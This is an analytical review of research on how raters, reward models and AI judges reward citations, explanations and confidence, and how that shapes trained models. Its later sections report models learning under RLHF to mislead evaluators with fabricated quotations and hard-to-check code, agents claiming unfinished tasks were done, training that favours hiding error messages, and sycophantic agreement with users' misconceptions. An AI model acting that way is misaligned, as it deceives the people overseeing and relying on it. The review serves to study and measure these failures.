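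The rater who believes the outdated page has made a reasonable inference. Suppose that 9 am, 10 am, 11 am and noon seemed equally likely beforehand, and that library pages list the right time in 90% of cases, with the errors spread evenly over the other times. The page should then raise the probability of "10 am" from 25% to 90%. If the link instead led to a forum post, and such posts were right only 40% of the time, the probability should rise only to 40%. Both links pass the "according to" test. Passing it therefore doesn't determine how probable the answer is or how much the source should raise that probability, since both also depend on how reliable the source is.

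### Citations in present systems

WebGPT and GopherCite are long obsolete, but AI search products now routinely cite sources. *CITECHOICE* (2026), a study of how document presentation affects which documents get cited, uses an instruction that its researchers wrote to resemble those of commercial products. The instruction includes "Cite every factual sentence" and tells the model to state what is missing if the sources are insufficient. Much less is public about how companies now tell raters to judge citations.

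Newer tests of "deep research" agents, which search the web and write long reports, score citations and facts separately. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports that the best system on one such test, DRACO, scored 65% for citation quality and 68% for factual accuracy. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) proposes that such reports link every key claim to specific evidence and keep contradictions between sources visible.

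Cited pages still often fail to support the statements that cite them. In September 2026, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Citation Matter?*, put about 3,600 health questions to Google and collected its AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries that appear with search results. They compared cited statements with the cited pages using an automated classifier and corrected for the classifier's errors. They estimate that the pages backed 57% of the statements, plus or minus about 12 percentage points. When a parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child bumped their head, the overview advised keeping the child awake, advice that none of the cited pages contained.

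In *Verified Misguidance*, Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026) used an AI judge to examine 761,495 citations from ten AI search models. About 31% of the citations misrepresented the cited page, and 27% led to an unsuitable kind of source, such as a personal blog for a medical question. Models that did well on one measure tended to do badly on the other. GPT-5 misrepresented its sources in 42% of citations but chose unsuitable ones in only 8%, while a Claude Haiku model had rates of 12% and 30%. A rater who checked only whether the page supported the sentence would favour the Claude Haiku model, while one who judged only the type of source would favour GPT-5.

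### Do people notice when a citation fails?

An early audit, *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023), compared the quality of citations with how useful the answers seemed. Liu, Zhang and Liang put 1,450 queries to each of four AI search engines. Trained raters scored how helpful and informative each answer was, from 1 to 5, before checking its citations with the "according to" test. On average, citations fully supported 51.5% of sentences, and 74.5% of citations supported the sentence they were attached to.

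| Search engine | Sentences fully supported | Citations that support their sentence | Perceived usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat | 58.7% | 89.5% | 4.34 |
| NeevaAI | 67.6% | 72.0% | 4.48 |
| perplexity.ai | 68.7% | 72.7% | 4.56 |
| YouChat | 11.1% | 63.6% | 4.62 |

Raters found YouChat the most useful of the four search engines, although its citations fully supported only one sentence in nine. Liu and colleagues report a correlation of −0.96 between citation accuracy and perceived usefulness. The averages for the four engines are enough to produce this correlation, so it is weak evidence about individual answers. The raters may have had good reason for their scores. Bing Chat tended to copy from its sources even when they did not address the question. Asked whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society, it copied passages about biological evolution, so its citations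 were accurate but its answer was unhelpful. Liu and colleagues did not measure truth, and they stress that being easy to verify is not the same as being factual.

Search Arena was a public website where users put questions to two anonymous AI search systems and voted for the answer they preferred. Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected about 12,000 votes over seven weeks and found that users tended to prefer answers with more citations.

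To test whether the content of the cited pages mattered, Miroyan and colleagues had an AI model compare claims with cited pages in about 800 conversations. The model labelled each citation as supporting the claim, irrelevant to it or contradicting it. The researchers then estimated how the number of each kind affected an answer's chance of winning. An advantage of one unit on their normalised scale multiplied the odds of winning by about 1.34 for supporting citations (coefficient 0.29) and 1.31 for irrelevant ones (coefficient 0.27). Contradicting citations had no significant effect. The researchers conclude that users do not distinguish between supporting and irrelevant citations.

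These results are correlations, and answers with more citations may be better in other ways. Some of the "irrelevant" citations led to related pages that nearly supported the claim, and any mistakes in the AI model's labels would make the two coefficients look more alike than they are. Users also voted for the answer they preferred, not the one they thought most likely to be true, and only about a fifth of their questions were simple factual ones.

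A randomised experiment avoids the problem of better answers having more citations. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, had 303 people ask a chatbot ten questions each and rate their trust in every answer from 1 to 10. After the chatbot answered, the researchers added zero, one or five citations. Some participants saw links from a web search for that answer, and others saw links taken at random from other people's questions. Even random citations increased trust, but by less than relevant ones. Five citations increased trust no more than one did.

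Participants could see a link's address by hovering over it, but they did so for only 10% of the answers with citations. When the links were random and participants hovered over them, they trusted the answer about as much as people who saw no citations (7.55 against 7.73, a difference that could be due to chance). This doesn't prove that checking lowered their trust, because people who already doubt an answer are more likely to check it.

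It is less clear whether additional citations help. Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026) found in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* that people judging answers to scientific questions preferred more diverse citations but fewer of them. This conflicts with the Search Arena result. There is therefore stronger evidence that people reward the presence of a citation than that they reward a large number.

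People can judge answers well when they use the evidence. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), 162 people judged whether AI answers were correct, each using one of three kinds of supporting information. The groups were right 81% to 86% of the time and did not differ significantly. But in two of the groups, the researchers replaced participants who repeatedly failed to open the information. Paid raters whose task requires them to check sources probably resemble these participants more than they resemble Ding's, most of whom took the links on trust.

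### What an unopened citation is worth

As with rationales, it is reasonable to trust an answer more because it has citations, even without opening them, if correct answers have citations more often than incorrect ones do. Recent audits give little sign that they do. Agnoli and colleagues had an AI judge grade the overviews against criteria written by physicians. Overviews without citations earned 40% of the available points for accuracy and completeness, and those with citations earned 39%. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) tested six chatbots on news questions. Those that cited sources more often were not significantly more accurate, although six systems are too few to rule out a relationship.

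Checking whether the cited pages backed an overview's statements would also have helped a rater little in predicting its accuracy score. Agnoli and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.01) between that score and the share of statements that the sources backed. This is weaker evidence against citations than it seems, because 89% of the accuracy points that overviews lost were for leaving out something the physicians wanted, and only 11% were for stating something wrong. Sources can back every sentence in an overview that leaves out something the physicians wanted, so the low correlation does not show that backed statements are as likely to be false as unbacked ones.

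## What do reward models and AI judges learn from such ratings?

If raters give credit for support, a reward model trained on their choices will learn to do the same. The harm depends on how heavily raters weigh support and on which answers are being compared. A short calculation can only illustrate the effect of these two factors, because nobody has measured how raters of AI answers weigh support against probability.

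### A reward that includes support

Developers usually assume that raters' choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, which *RewardUQ* (2026) treats as standard. Every answer has a score *s*, and the chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(s_B − s_A))

Answers with equal scores each win half the time. An answer that leads by one point wins 73% of comparisons, and one that leads by two points wins 88%. With enough comparisons and a flexible enough model, training recovers the raters' scores, apart from a constant added to every score for a given prompt, which doesn't affect comparisons.

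A rater who cared only about truth could score each answer by its log odds, log[P / (1 − P)]. This is 0 for an answer with a 50% chance of being true, 2.2 for 90% and −2.2 for 10%. Suppose that the rater also gives credit for support, measured by the log likelihood ratio, with a weight *w*:

score = log odds of truth + w × support

By Bayes' rule, the log likelihood ratio equals the log odds after the evidence minus the log odds before it. The score is therefore

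score = (1 + w) × log odds after − w × log odds before

The last term penalizes a claim for having been likely before the evidence. For example, two claims might both be 90% likely now, though one was 90% likely before the evidence and the other 50%. If w is 1, they score 2.2 and 4.4, so raters prefer the second claim 90% of the time, although it is no more likely to be true. When w is very large, the score depends almost entirely on the likelihood ratio and hardly at all on how common something is to begin with. A rater like that would always diagnose a rare disease after a positive test, which psychologists call base-rate neglect.

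The scores below use the same invented percentages for O., the violin graduate, as before.

| Claim about O. | Probability before and after | Score at w = 0 | Score at w = 0.5 | Score at w = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owns an umbrella | 90% / 90% | 2.20 | 2.20 | 2.20 |
| Gives music lessons | 2% / 40% | −0.41 | 1.34 | 3.08 |
| Expert mountaineer | 1% / 1% | −4.60 | −4.60 | −4.60 |
| Mountaineer and owns an umbrella | 0.9% / 0.9% | −4.70 | −4.70 | −4.70 |
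| Mountaineer and gives lessons | 0.02% / 0.4% | −5.52 | −4.02 | −2.52 |

At w = 0, "mountaineer and gives lessons" scores 0.92 points below "mountaineer", but it has 3.0 points more support, so it scores higher once w exceeds about 0.31. Raters would prefer it to "mountaineer" in 28% of comparisons at w = 0 and 89% at w = 1. "Gives lessons" scores 2.60 points below "owns an umbrella" at w = 0 and has 3.49 points more support, so it scores higher once w exceeds about 0.75.

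The violinist experiment gives a rough idea of how large w can be. Participants estimated that 35% of violin graduates who climb mountains give lessons, so people with a w of 0 would choose "mountaineer and gives lessons" about 35% as often as "mountaineer". Instead, 20 people chose the pair and six chose "mountaineer", which is 3.3 times as often. If the degree supports the pair as strongly as in the invented example, w is about 0.75. Participants' estimate for the umbrella, 67%, predicts four choices of the umbrella pair for every six of "mountaineer". The actual counts were four and six, though with only ten people the exact match is partly luck. The estimate of w assumes that everyone has the same scores and that their choices differ only by chance, and it is weak evidence about raters, who face a different task.

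### When this does harm

If all the candidate answers were equally likely before the evidence, the penalty is the same for each and cancels, so the reward model ranks them by probability, as it should. A library's possible opening times might be roughly equally likely beforehand, as might the options in a well-balanced multiple-choice question. In such cases, rewarding support even makes the raters look more consistent, because it multiplies every difference in log odds by 1 + w.

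Candidate answers often differ in how probable they were initially, though. A detailed answer starts out less probable than a bare one, a specific diagnosis less probable than a general one, and a surprising explanation less probable than a dull one. In each case, the penalty favours the answer that was initially less probable.

Picking the best of many answers makes this worse. Suppose that 95% of a system's answers resemble "owns an umbrella", which has a 90% probability both before and after the evidence, and 5% resemble "gives music lessons", whose probability rises from 2% to 40%. A reward model with w = 1 will pick an answer of the second kind whenever there is one among the candidates.

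| Answers to choose from | Chance that at least one is of the second kind | Average reward of the chosen answer | Chance that the chosen answer is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 2.24 | 88% |
| 4 | 19% | 2.36 | 81% |
| 16 | 56% | 2.69 | 62% |
| 64 | 96% | 3.05 | 42% |

The reward rises with every row while accuracy falls by more than half. Researchers call this over-optimisation, which means selecting or training so hard on a reward model's score that the score keeps improving after the real quality has started to drop. The best version of WebGPT chose among 64 answers, so the number of candidates in the last row is plausible. With w = 0.5, the same selection does no harm, because "owns an umbrella" still scores higher. Whether a modest preference for support reduces accuracy can therefore depend on the set of candidates.

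Reinforcement learning pushes in the same direction. In the idealised solution, training multiplies how often the model gives each answer by e^(score/β), then rescales the results to total 100%. Here β is the strength of the penalty for straying from the original model. At w = 1 and β = 1, answers of the second kind would rise from 5% to 11%. With a weaker penalty, β = 0.1, they would make up 99.7%. Real training stops well short of the idealised solution, but it shifts answers in the same direction, and the penalty limits how far they shift.

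Ordinary checks on a reward model or AI judge could easily miss this. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026), GPT-5 scored four answers to each of 5,000 prompts from 0 to 100. Its scores correlated at 0.47 with the reference scores, which many developers would accept. But choosing the answer it scored highest captured only 21% of what perfect selection would have gained over random choice.

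Most of the correlation came from agreement about which prompts had good answers. Among answers to the same prompt, the correlation was only 0.27, and selection depends on that figure alone. A penalty on likely answers also operates within a prompt, so it could make selection much worse without lowering the overall correlation much. Landesberg did not look for such a penalty, and much of the loss arose simply because GPT-5 gave two answers the same score in about two-thirds of comparisons. The study covers a single round of selection, not repeated training.

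### Reward models prefer confident answers

No study has tried to estimate w in a real reward model. The closest evidence is about stated confidence, which is easier to vary without changing the answer.

Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, added a random confidence score, either high (7 to 10) or low (0 to 3), to pairs of preferred and rejected answers from RewardBench, a standard test of reward models. They tested a conventional reward model and a language model trained directly on preferences, from which one can calculate an implied reward. When two answers differed only in their confidence score, both models consistently favoured the one with the higher score, even if the benchmark marked that answer as rejected. When the preferred answer had a low score and the rejected one had a high score, both models chose the rejected answer much more often than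 they had without the scores.

Reward models can reject a correct answer because it expresses uncertainty. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models, including the one that led an updated version of RewardBench, on questions with known answers. All five scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated flatly than when it followed the words "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". Adding these words to the correct answer reduced the models' accuracy at choosing it by an average of 22.6%.

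Fein and colleagues also used the reward models to select a "low", "medium" or "high" confidence label for an answer. In a good reward model, the selected label should depend heavily on whether the answer is right. The correlation between the selected label and correctness was 0.35 for the best of the five models and almost zero for the worst.

Preferring confident answers makes sense when they are more often right, but the numbers and phrases expressing confidence in these studies were unrelated to whether the answers were true. A reward model that could tell right from wrong would score wrong answers higher when they sounded unsure. These results still don't test w, because confidence is at most the writer's claim that an answer is true, and neither study varied how well the question supported the answer or how likely the answer was to begin with.

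Leng and colleagues also found that models' stated confidence was spread over the scale before reinforcement learning or direct preference training and bunched near the top afterwards. They describe ordinary reinforcement learning as making confidence less accurate, but their figures are mixed. When Llama 3 8B answered directly, the gap between its confidence and its accuracy was smaller after reinforcement learning on four of the six datasets, partly because it got more questions right.

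The damage is clearer when some training prompts asked for a confidence score and the ordinary reward model scored the reply. Before this training, a right answer from Llama 3 8B on science questions had a 61% chance of carrying higher confidence than a wrong one, counting ties as half. Afterwards that fell to 50%, no better than chance. On commonsense questions it fell from 59% to 51%. For Mistral 7B, the other model tested, the changes on these two datasets were smaller and went in opposite directions.

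### Does the bias come from the raters?

Human raters may be one source of this preference, since ordinary raters in an earlier study wrongly thought that cautious outputs contained more factual errors than normal ones. But the preference could also come from the language model that the reward model is built on, or from how developers choose and filter the data.

Three of the reward models that Fein and colleagues tested were trained with the same pipeline, Skywork-Reward-V2, but built on different language models. Their correlations between preferred confidence and correctness were 0.35, 0.18 and 0.07. The ratings can't explain these differences, because the pipeline was the same. The model with the 0.07 correlation is much smaller, but the other two are about the same size.

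Length bias is also a reason not to infer raters' preferences directly from reward models. According to *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (2024), earlier studies had found that models wrote much longer answers after training on human feedback without improving the content, and that a reward for length alone could reproduce most of the gains. This would fit raters who trust longer explanations more, as the participants in Steyvers's experiments did. Developers then curated their data to remove the preference. On school mathematics problems, Fein and colleagues found that several newer reward models sometimes chose a concise wrong answer over a wordy correct one. Anyone who inferred raters' preferences from these models would conclude that raters dislike long answers.

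Fein and colleagues also found that rewards depend slightly on whether a text resembles the writing of particular language models. The correlations averaged about 0.1 but reached 0.2 to 0.4 for some models. This dependence seems unlikely to reflect human judgments about truth.

Testing finished reward models, as both teams did, can't show where a bias began. To trace a bias to raters, researchers would have to look for it in the ratings and then check whether it grows or shrinks in a reward model trained on them.

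### AI judges and plausible explanations

Developers increasingly use AI judges in place of human raters, partly because they are cheap enough to score millions of answers. The judges' errors matter because developers can train other models on their verdicts. But those errors are poor evidence about people, because an AI judge might have picked up human habits from its training text or might fail for reasons no human shares.

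*A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) is the cleanest test of how rationales affect AI judges. In it, 14 judges that can read images assessed whether answers to questions about medical scans, charts and other pictures were correct. GPT-5.4 mini wrote one answer to each of 180 questions; 84 answers were correct and 96 were incorrect. The judges saw the image, the question and the answer, but no reference answer, and chose one of four verdicts from "definitely incorrect" to "definitely correct".

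Cai and colleagues kept the answers fixed and varied the text that came with them. The judges saw either no explanation, a plain justification, the step-by-step reasoning that GPT-5.4 mini had written with its answer, or an argument rewritten to persuade with one of 41 techniques, such as flattery or threats.

There were also two controls: a vacuous one, which was a generic paragraph that would fit any question, beginning "After carefully examining the image and considering all relevant factors", and a mismatched one, which was reasoning taken from a different question in the same field. The table gives averages over the 14 judges, with changes in d′ and c measured from the condition without an explanation.

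| Shown with the answer | Correct answers accepted | Incorrect answers accepted | Change in d′ | Change in c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 76.7% | 57.6% | – | – |
| Plain justification | 87.4% | 70.3% | +0.04 | −0.39 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 88.3% | 71.4% | +0.09 | −0.45 |
| Persuasive argument | 87.4% | 70.1% | +0.06 | −0.39 |
| Vacuous text | 74.9% | 54.5% | +0.02 | +0.08 |
| Mismatched reasoning | 46.0% | 25.5% | +0.05 | +0.95 |

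Judges rejected incorrect answers less often with each of the three real explanations, by 12.5 to 13.8 percentage points. They became more willing to accept both correct and incorrect answers, and this shift in their acceptance criterion was too large to be chance. Their ability to tell the two apart did not clearly change, as the changes in d′ were all small enough to be chance. When given an explanation, judges accepted 36% to 39% of the incorrect answers that they themselves had called "definitely incorrect" without one.

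More than half of the answers were incorrect, so if both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the best criterion would have been slightly strict. The judges were lenient to begin with (c is about −0.46, calculated from the averages) and became more so. But they also rejected fewer correct answers, so overall accuracy fell by less than two points and doesn't show most of this shift.

In the controls, an explanation made judges more lenient only when it bore on the answer. Extra text alone did not have this effect, since the vacuous paragraph made judges slightly stricter. Mismatched reasoning made them far stricter, much as human raters in an earlier study found more factual errors in outputs written for a different prompt.

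This partly fits the idea that judges reward support. Cai and colleagues used a separate language model to estimate how strongly each text implied its answer. Plain justifications scored 0.70 on average, step-by-step reasoning scored 0.49, and the two controls scored close to zero. Yet step-by-step reasoning misled judges at least as much as plain justifications. Across the 41 techniques, how rhetorical an argument was had no relation to how much it misled judges. Giving some coherent reason for the answer seems to have been enough to mislead them.

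Twelve of the 14 judges became more lenient. One exception, Gemini 3.1 Pro, became slightly stricter, and by the same amount whether the text was a real explanation or the vacuous paragraph, so it reacted to the presence of text and hardly at all to the reasons. The other exception, GPT-5.6 Luna, became better at telling correct from incorrect answers with every kind of text except the mismatched reasoning. Since even the vacuous paragraph helped, the improvement can't have come from the content of the explanations. In a second test, about locating objects in photographs, explanations made Luna accept more wrong answers.

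Cai and colleagues ran the commercial judges at the lowest reasoning setting, which probably made them easier to mislead. The average judge answered only 52% of the questions correctly on its own, so many judges had little besides the explanation to judge by. But even on 70 easy questions, which the judges themselves answered with 93% accuracy, persuasive arguments for wrong answers made the judges reject fewer of those answers (77%, down from 84%). The effect persisted when the judges gave numerical scores. It grew when the answer and explanation came as one continuous text, which is how most chatbots write.

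As in the human studies of rationales, nobody calculated how much each explanation should have changed the probability of its answer.

### Believing the agent's own account

The same problem can arise when an AI agent reports on its own work. *OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, July 2026) tests how well AI judges can tell whether an agent has completed a task on a computer or phone. It has 1,019 recorded attempts, each labelled by three people, and 57% of them failed. A judge sees the last five screenshots and a written record of the agent's actions and stated reasoning at every step.

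The best of the 27 judges, Claude Opus 4.8, was right 89.7% of the time. Its accuracy fell to 69.7% on a subset of 284 hard cases, mostly ones that had divided the human annotators. Since 70% of the attempts in that subset were failures, calling every one a failure would have done about as well. Across all judges, wrongly accepting a failed attempt was three times as common as wrongly rejecting a successful one. In the wrongly accepted attempts, the agent had typically said it was finished when it was not.

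Sun and colleagues then changed what the judges saw. Removing the written record reversed 22.7% of verdicts. Changing the screenshots reversed only 5% to 7%, no more than rerunning the same judge with some randomness did. They conclude that judges rely more on the agent's narrative than on the screen, and that this explains the leniency.

The comparison isn't quite fair to the judges, because the written record includes the agent's actions, which are good evidence of what happened. Removing only the stated reasoning, which is closer to a rationale, reversed 11.6% of verdicts. The screenshot tests changed how many images the judges saw, or which ones, but always left at least one.

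Judges also became less accurate without the text, by 7.2 points when all of it was removed and by 1.8 when only the reasoning was. Using the text therefore helped them overall. But in the minority of attempts where the agent's account is wrong, the judges tend to make the same mistakes. A majority vote of the top three was only about one point more accurate than the best judge alone. A reward model trained on such verdicts would learn these shared errors.

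### Conjunction errors in AI models

An AI judge could also commit the conjunction fallacy. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues, October 2026) tested for this in Jev, a commercial model that chooses quickly between given options and returns probabilities instead of text. Jev had to choose whether a person was more likely to have a certain job, or to have that job and belong to an activist group.

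Jev was right in all 500 responses to the problem as originally worded in the psychology literature, but wrong in all 500 responses to an edited version, with an average confidence of about 95%. Imperatrice and colleagues then wrote 30 new scenarios, and Jev broke the conjunction rule in 54% of its responses. It was always wrong on nine scenarios and always right on eleven. On two others, it was never right with the options in one order and always right with the order reversed.

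Jev may be recalling the answer to the famous version. Imperatrice and colleagues note that their results do not establish this, but other models have behaved similarly. In *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025) edited well-known puzzles so that the answers became obvious. Models of the time did well on the originals but often failed the easy versions. They did better when the same easy problem had an unfamiliar setting, which suggests that they had been recalling the solution to the famous puzzle.

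General-purpose models seem to do much better than Jev. In *OptimismBench* (2026), a study of language model forecasts, three of five models never broke the conjunction rule in English, and the other two broke it on 5% and 10% of items. The gap may overstate the difference between the models, because the two tests used different problems and Jev's were partly designed to vary how plausible the added event was.

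Even Jev's errors do not show that it rewards evidential support. Its sensitivity to the order of the options is unrelated to evidence, and the researchers did not measure how strongly each description supported the added event. Asking an AI judge the violinist question would be a better test.

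## Does training on human ratings make answers more convincing than correct?

A model in training can raise its reward by being right more often or by looking right more often. When a question is too hard for the model, it can only do the second. If the reward model scores the resulting answers highly but people can tell they are wrong, developers will notice when they read them. If the answers fool people too, human ratings go up and the developers conclude that the model has improved.

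### Wrong answers that more people accepted

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested for this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* by training one small model to answer reading questions and another to write programs, and having people judge each model's output from before and after reinforcement learning.

The reading questions came from QuALITY, a dataset of questions about passages that are typically around 3,700 words long. The model had to choose between the correct answer and the most tempting wrong one, then argue for its choice. Wen and colleagues tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgments of similar answers and arguments, and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where users compare answers from two models.

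The programming problems came from APPS, where a program counts as correct only if it passes every test for the problem, 34 on average. There were too few human judgments of programs to train a reward model, so the researchers first observed how people check programs. Because people wrote about 2.4 simple tests each time, the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests. This reward's correlation with human verdicts (0.59) was almost as high as the correlation between different people's verdicts (0.63).

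In the main evaluation, 35 experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer to a question about a passage. They could consult the passage, but most people would need about 15 minutes to read all of it. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes to judge each program and could write and run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgments.

| Task and reward | Wrong answers accepted | Verdicts that were mistaken | Rise in approval |
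|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% | 6.0 points |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena reward model | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 9.4 points |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% | 14.3 points |

Acceptance of wrong answers rose by 24.1 percentage points on reading with the task-specific reward model, and by 18.3 points on programming. These figures cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. Overall, the models were hardly more accurate after training.

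The other two columns suggest that the extra approval went almost entirely to wrong answers. For programs, approval rose by 14.3 points and mistaken verdicts by 14.4. If correctness stayed the same, almost every extra approval was a mistake. With the Chatbot Arena reward model, about nine in ten extra approvals were mistakes. With the task-specific reward model, mistakes rose by more than approval did, so evaluators must also have accepted fewer of the right answers. People here seem to have become worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, whereas in the studies of rationales, explanations often made people readier to accept both.

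Evaluators used the full three minutes on answers to reading questions both before and after training, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so carelessness doesn't explain this. When Wen and colleagues rewarded only answers that were actually correct, the models improved and their wrong answers misled people far less often, so reinforcement learning itself doesn't explain it either.

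### How the trained models convinced people

The trained reading model often supported its wrong answers with invented evidence. In one case, when asked about the effect of redirecting funds towards open-access journals, the model wrongly answered that publishers would have more money. It added what looked like quotations, with figures for the billions that open access would bring to the British and American economies. Wen and colleagues classify this evidence as fabricated. The evaluator was persuaded because the "statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct".

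Even if those figures were genuine, they would barely support the answer, because a gain to the national economy doesn't necessarily benefit publishers. The evaluator seems to have rewarded the answer more for appearing to have evidence than for any support the evidence gave.

The model had also invented evidence before training, but evaluators often found it irrelevant or nonsensical. Training made the invented evidence more convincing. The trained model also picked real sentences from the passage that seemed to favour a wrong answer, which misled even people who checked the quotations. Its arguments were also more consistent than those of the untrained model, which sometimes began by defending one option and ended by defending the other.

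Wrong programs from the trained model could pass all of the three to five tests an evaluator wrote, although the model had never seen those tests. Before training, wrong programs typically failed the first test. The trained model's programs were also harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so evaluators had to rely on their tests. In one case, the trained model's program passed 26.8% of the full set of tests and the untrained model's passed 58.3%, but only the trained model's program passed every test the evaluator tried.

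Even a rater who reasons well can be misled. If training makes convincing rationales as common with incorrect answers as with correct ones, a rater who trusts them as much as was justified before training will be too confident. The same applies to a rater who trusts answers because they pass a few simple tests.

### The bugs in the experiment

Wen's team presents its training method as standard practice. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found reasons to disagree:

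- In the reading task, the reward models received the question, the options and the argument, but not the passage. They had no means of checking an answer or of telling a real quotation from an invented one.
- The answering model received only the beginning of the passage. GPT-4o judged that in 86% to 88% of cases this was too little to determine the correct answer.
- In the programming task, the code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions. It also limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable code.

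When Chandna and colleagues repeated the reading experiment with the Chatbot Arena reward model, reward rose and accuracy slipped, as in the original. The trained model also gave the same letter about 98% of the time, so it was no longer meaningfully choosing between the options.

They then corrected this one experiment. They gave both models the whole passage, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, which can take longer texts, and had the model reason before answering. They also rewrote the reward model's prompt to ask for a judgment of correctness and warn against unverified quotations. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% as the reward rose, whereas in the original experiment it had fallen from about 52% to about 50%.

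Chandna and colleagues' own follow-up doesn't support their claim that the missing text was the sole cause of the original reward hacking. They kept the new model and prompts but removed the full passages again. Accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose, so the new model or the new prompts had changed the result.

The follow-up also doesn't show that the answers had stopped becoming more persuasive. Chandna and colleagues define reward hacking as reward rising while accuracy falls. A model that kept guessing while its arguments became more persuasive would have flat accuracy, so it wouldn't meet this definition. Only human evaluators could determine whether the arguments had become more misleading, and Chandna's team didn't repeat the human evaluation.

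Wen's team replied that the reward models' flaws were intentional. It argued that people with limited time can't check every answer against a long article, so a reward model that doesn't see the article imitates realistic supervision. It added that many developers also have to shorten texts. Chandna and colleagues object that Wen's paper never mentions these choices. This is slightly unfair, because an appendix lists the reward models' inputs, which don't include the article, but the paper doesn't discuss leaving it out or shortening the texts.

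The human result is valid as a measurement, because the evaluators had the passage and still accepted many more wrong answers after the model was trained. But the experiment does not show that standard training produces an effect of this size, because neither the reward model nor the answering model had the passage. The reward model could reward only how an argument read, and the answering model could do little except improve that. Under those conditions, looking supported was almost the only way to earn reward.

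The criticism applies less to the programming result. Chandna and colleagues would be surprised if the cut-off text explained most of it. But the reward in that experiment came from two automatic tests, so the result shows the effect of a reward that copies people's weak checks rather than the effect of ratings from people.

Chandna and colleagues accept the broader claim that optimising for human approval gives models an incentive to mislead. They call it "clearly true both in theory" and in practice, but note that the practical cases came from feedback from ordinary users, not from paid raters.

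### Raters who see only part of what happened

The missing passage is an extreme case of a common problem. An AI agent may take thousands of steps on a task while the rater sees only a summary or the final result. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) worked out mathematically what training rewards in this situation.

In their model, a rater sees part of what happened, forms a belief about the rest, and scores the behaviour by the value it would have on average if that belief were right. Training on such scores maximises how good the behaviour looks. For any piece of behaviour,

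apparent value = true value + overestimate − underestimate

where the overestimate is how far the rater's score is too high and the underestimate is how far it is too low. At least one of them is always zero.

Suppose the behaviour that looks best to the rater isn't the best behaviour. It then has a lower true value than the best behaviour but a higher apparent value, so the rater must overestimate it more on average, underestimate it less, or both. Lang and colleagues call the larger overestimate "deceptive inflation". When the model gives up some true value to avoid being underrated, they call it "overjustification". They prove that at least one of the two must occur, provided that the same events always look the same to the rater.

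Their main example is an assistant that installs software while the rater sees only a log. Suppose, with invented values, that a successful installation is worth 1, no attempt is worth 0 and a failure with a visible error message is worth −1. A failure with a hidden message is worth −2, because nobody will know to fix it. When the log contains nothing about the installation, the rater can't tell a hidden failure from no attempt. A rater who thinks a hidden failure is 20% likely will score such a log at −0.4, well above the −1 for a visible error message. Training will therefore favour hiding errors as long as the rater puts the chance of a hidden failure below 50%.

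Too much suspicion causes the opposite problem. In another example, a successful installation normally produces no message, and when the assistant shows no message, the rater suspects that it did nothing. The assistant learns to print a long log that the rater would rather not read.

Neither rater confuses support with probability. Each judges the likely value of what happened as well as their beliefs allow, but training still goes wrong because the model influences what the rater sees and the rater's beliefs don't account for this. Lang and colleagues show that the distortion would vanish if the rater reasoned perfectly and knew exactly how the model behaves. Persuading raters to report probability would therefore not be enough, because they would also need to know how often the current model's failures look like successes.

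If developers knew what raters believe about the unseen part, they could correct for those beliefs when learning the reward. In four small simulations where ordinary training chose the wrong behaviour, this correction led to the best behaviour in three. In the fourth, a successful installation looks identical whether or not the assistant suppressed error messages, so developers can't learn from the ratings how much the rater would mind the suppression. Lang and colleagues also acknowledge that nobody knows real raters' beliefs in the detail the method requires.

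### Agreeing with the user's mistakes

Answers can also win approval by agreeing with the person who asked, which researchers call sycophancy. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested how often people and a reward model prefer sycophantic answers to truthful ones.

The researchers collected 266 misconceptions, such as the belief that the sun looks yellow from space, and wrote prompts in which a user states one and asks for a comment. A bare correction said something like "that doesn't seem right to me". A fuller correction explained why the user was wrong. The sycophantic answer agreed with the user and argued for the misconception, for instance by claiming that NASA's cameras have filters that make the sun look white. To make the sycophantic answers as persuasive as possible, the researchers generated 4,096 for each misconception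 and kept the one that a reward model scored highest.

The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored the sycophantic answer above the bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored the fuller correction above the sycophantic answer, but on the hardest misconceptions it scored the sycophantic answer higher 45% of the time.

Agreement alone can't explain this difference, because both corrections disagree with the user. The fuller correction adds reasons and sounds less hesitant. The reward model's scores seem to have depended on those qualities as well as on agreement.

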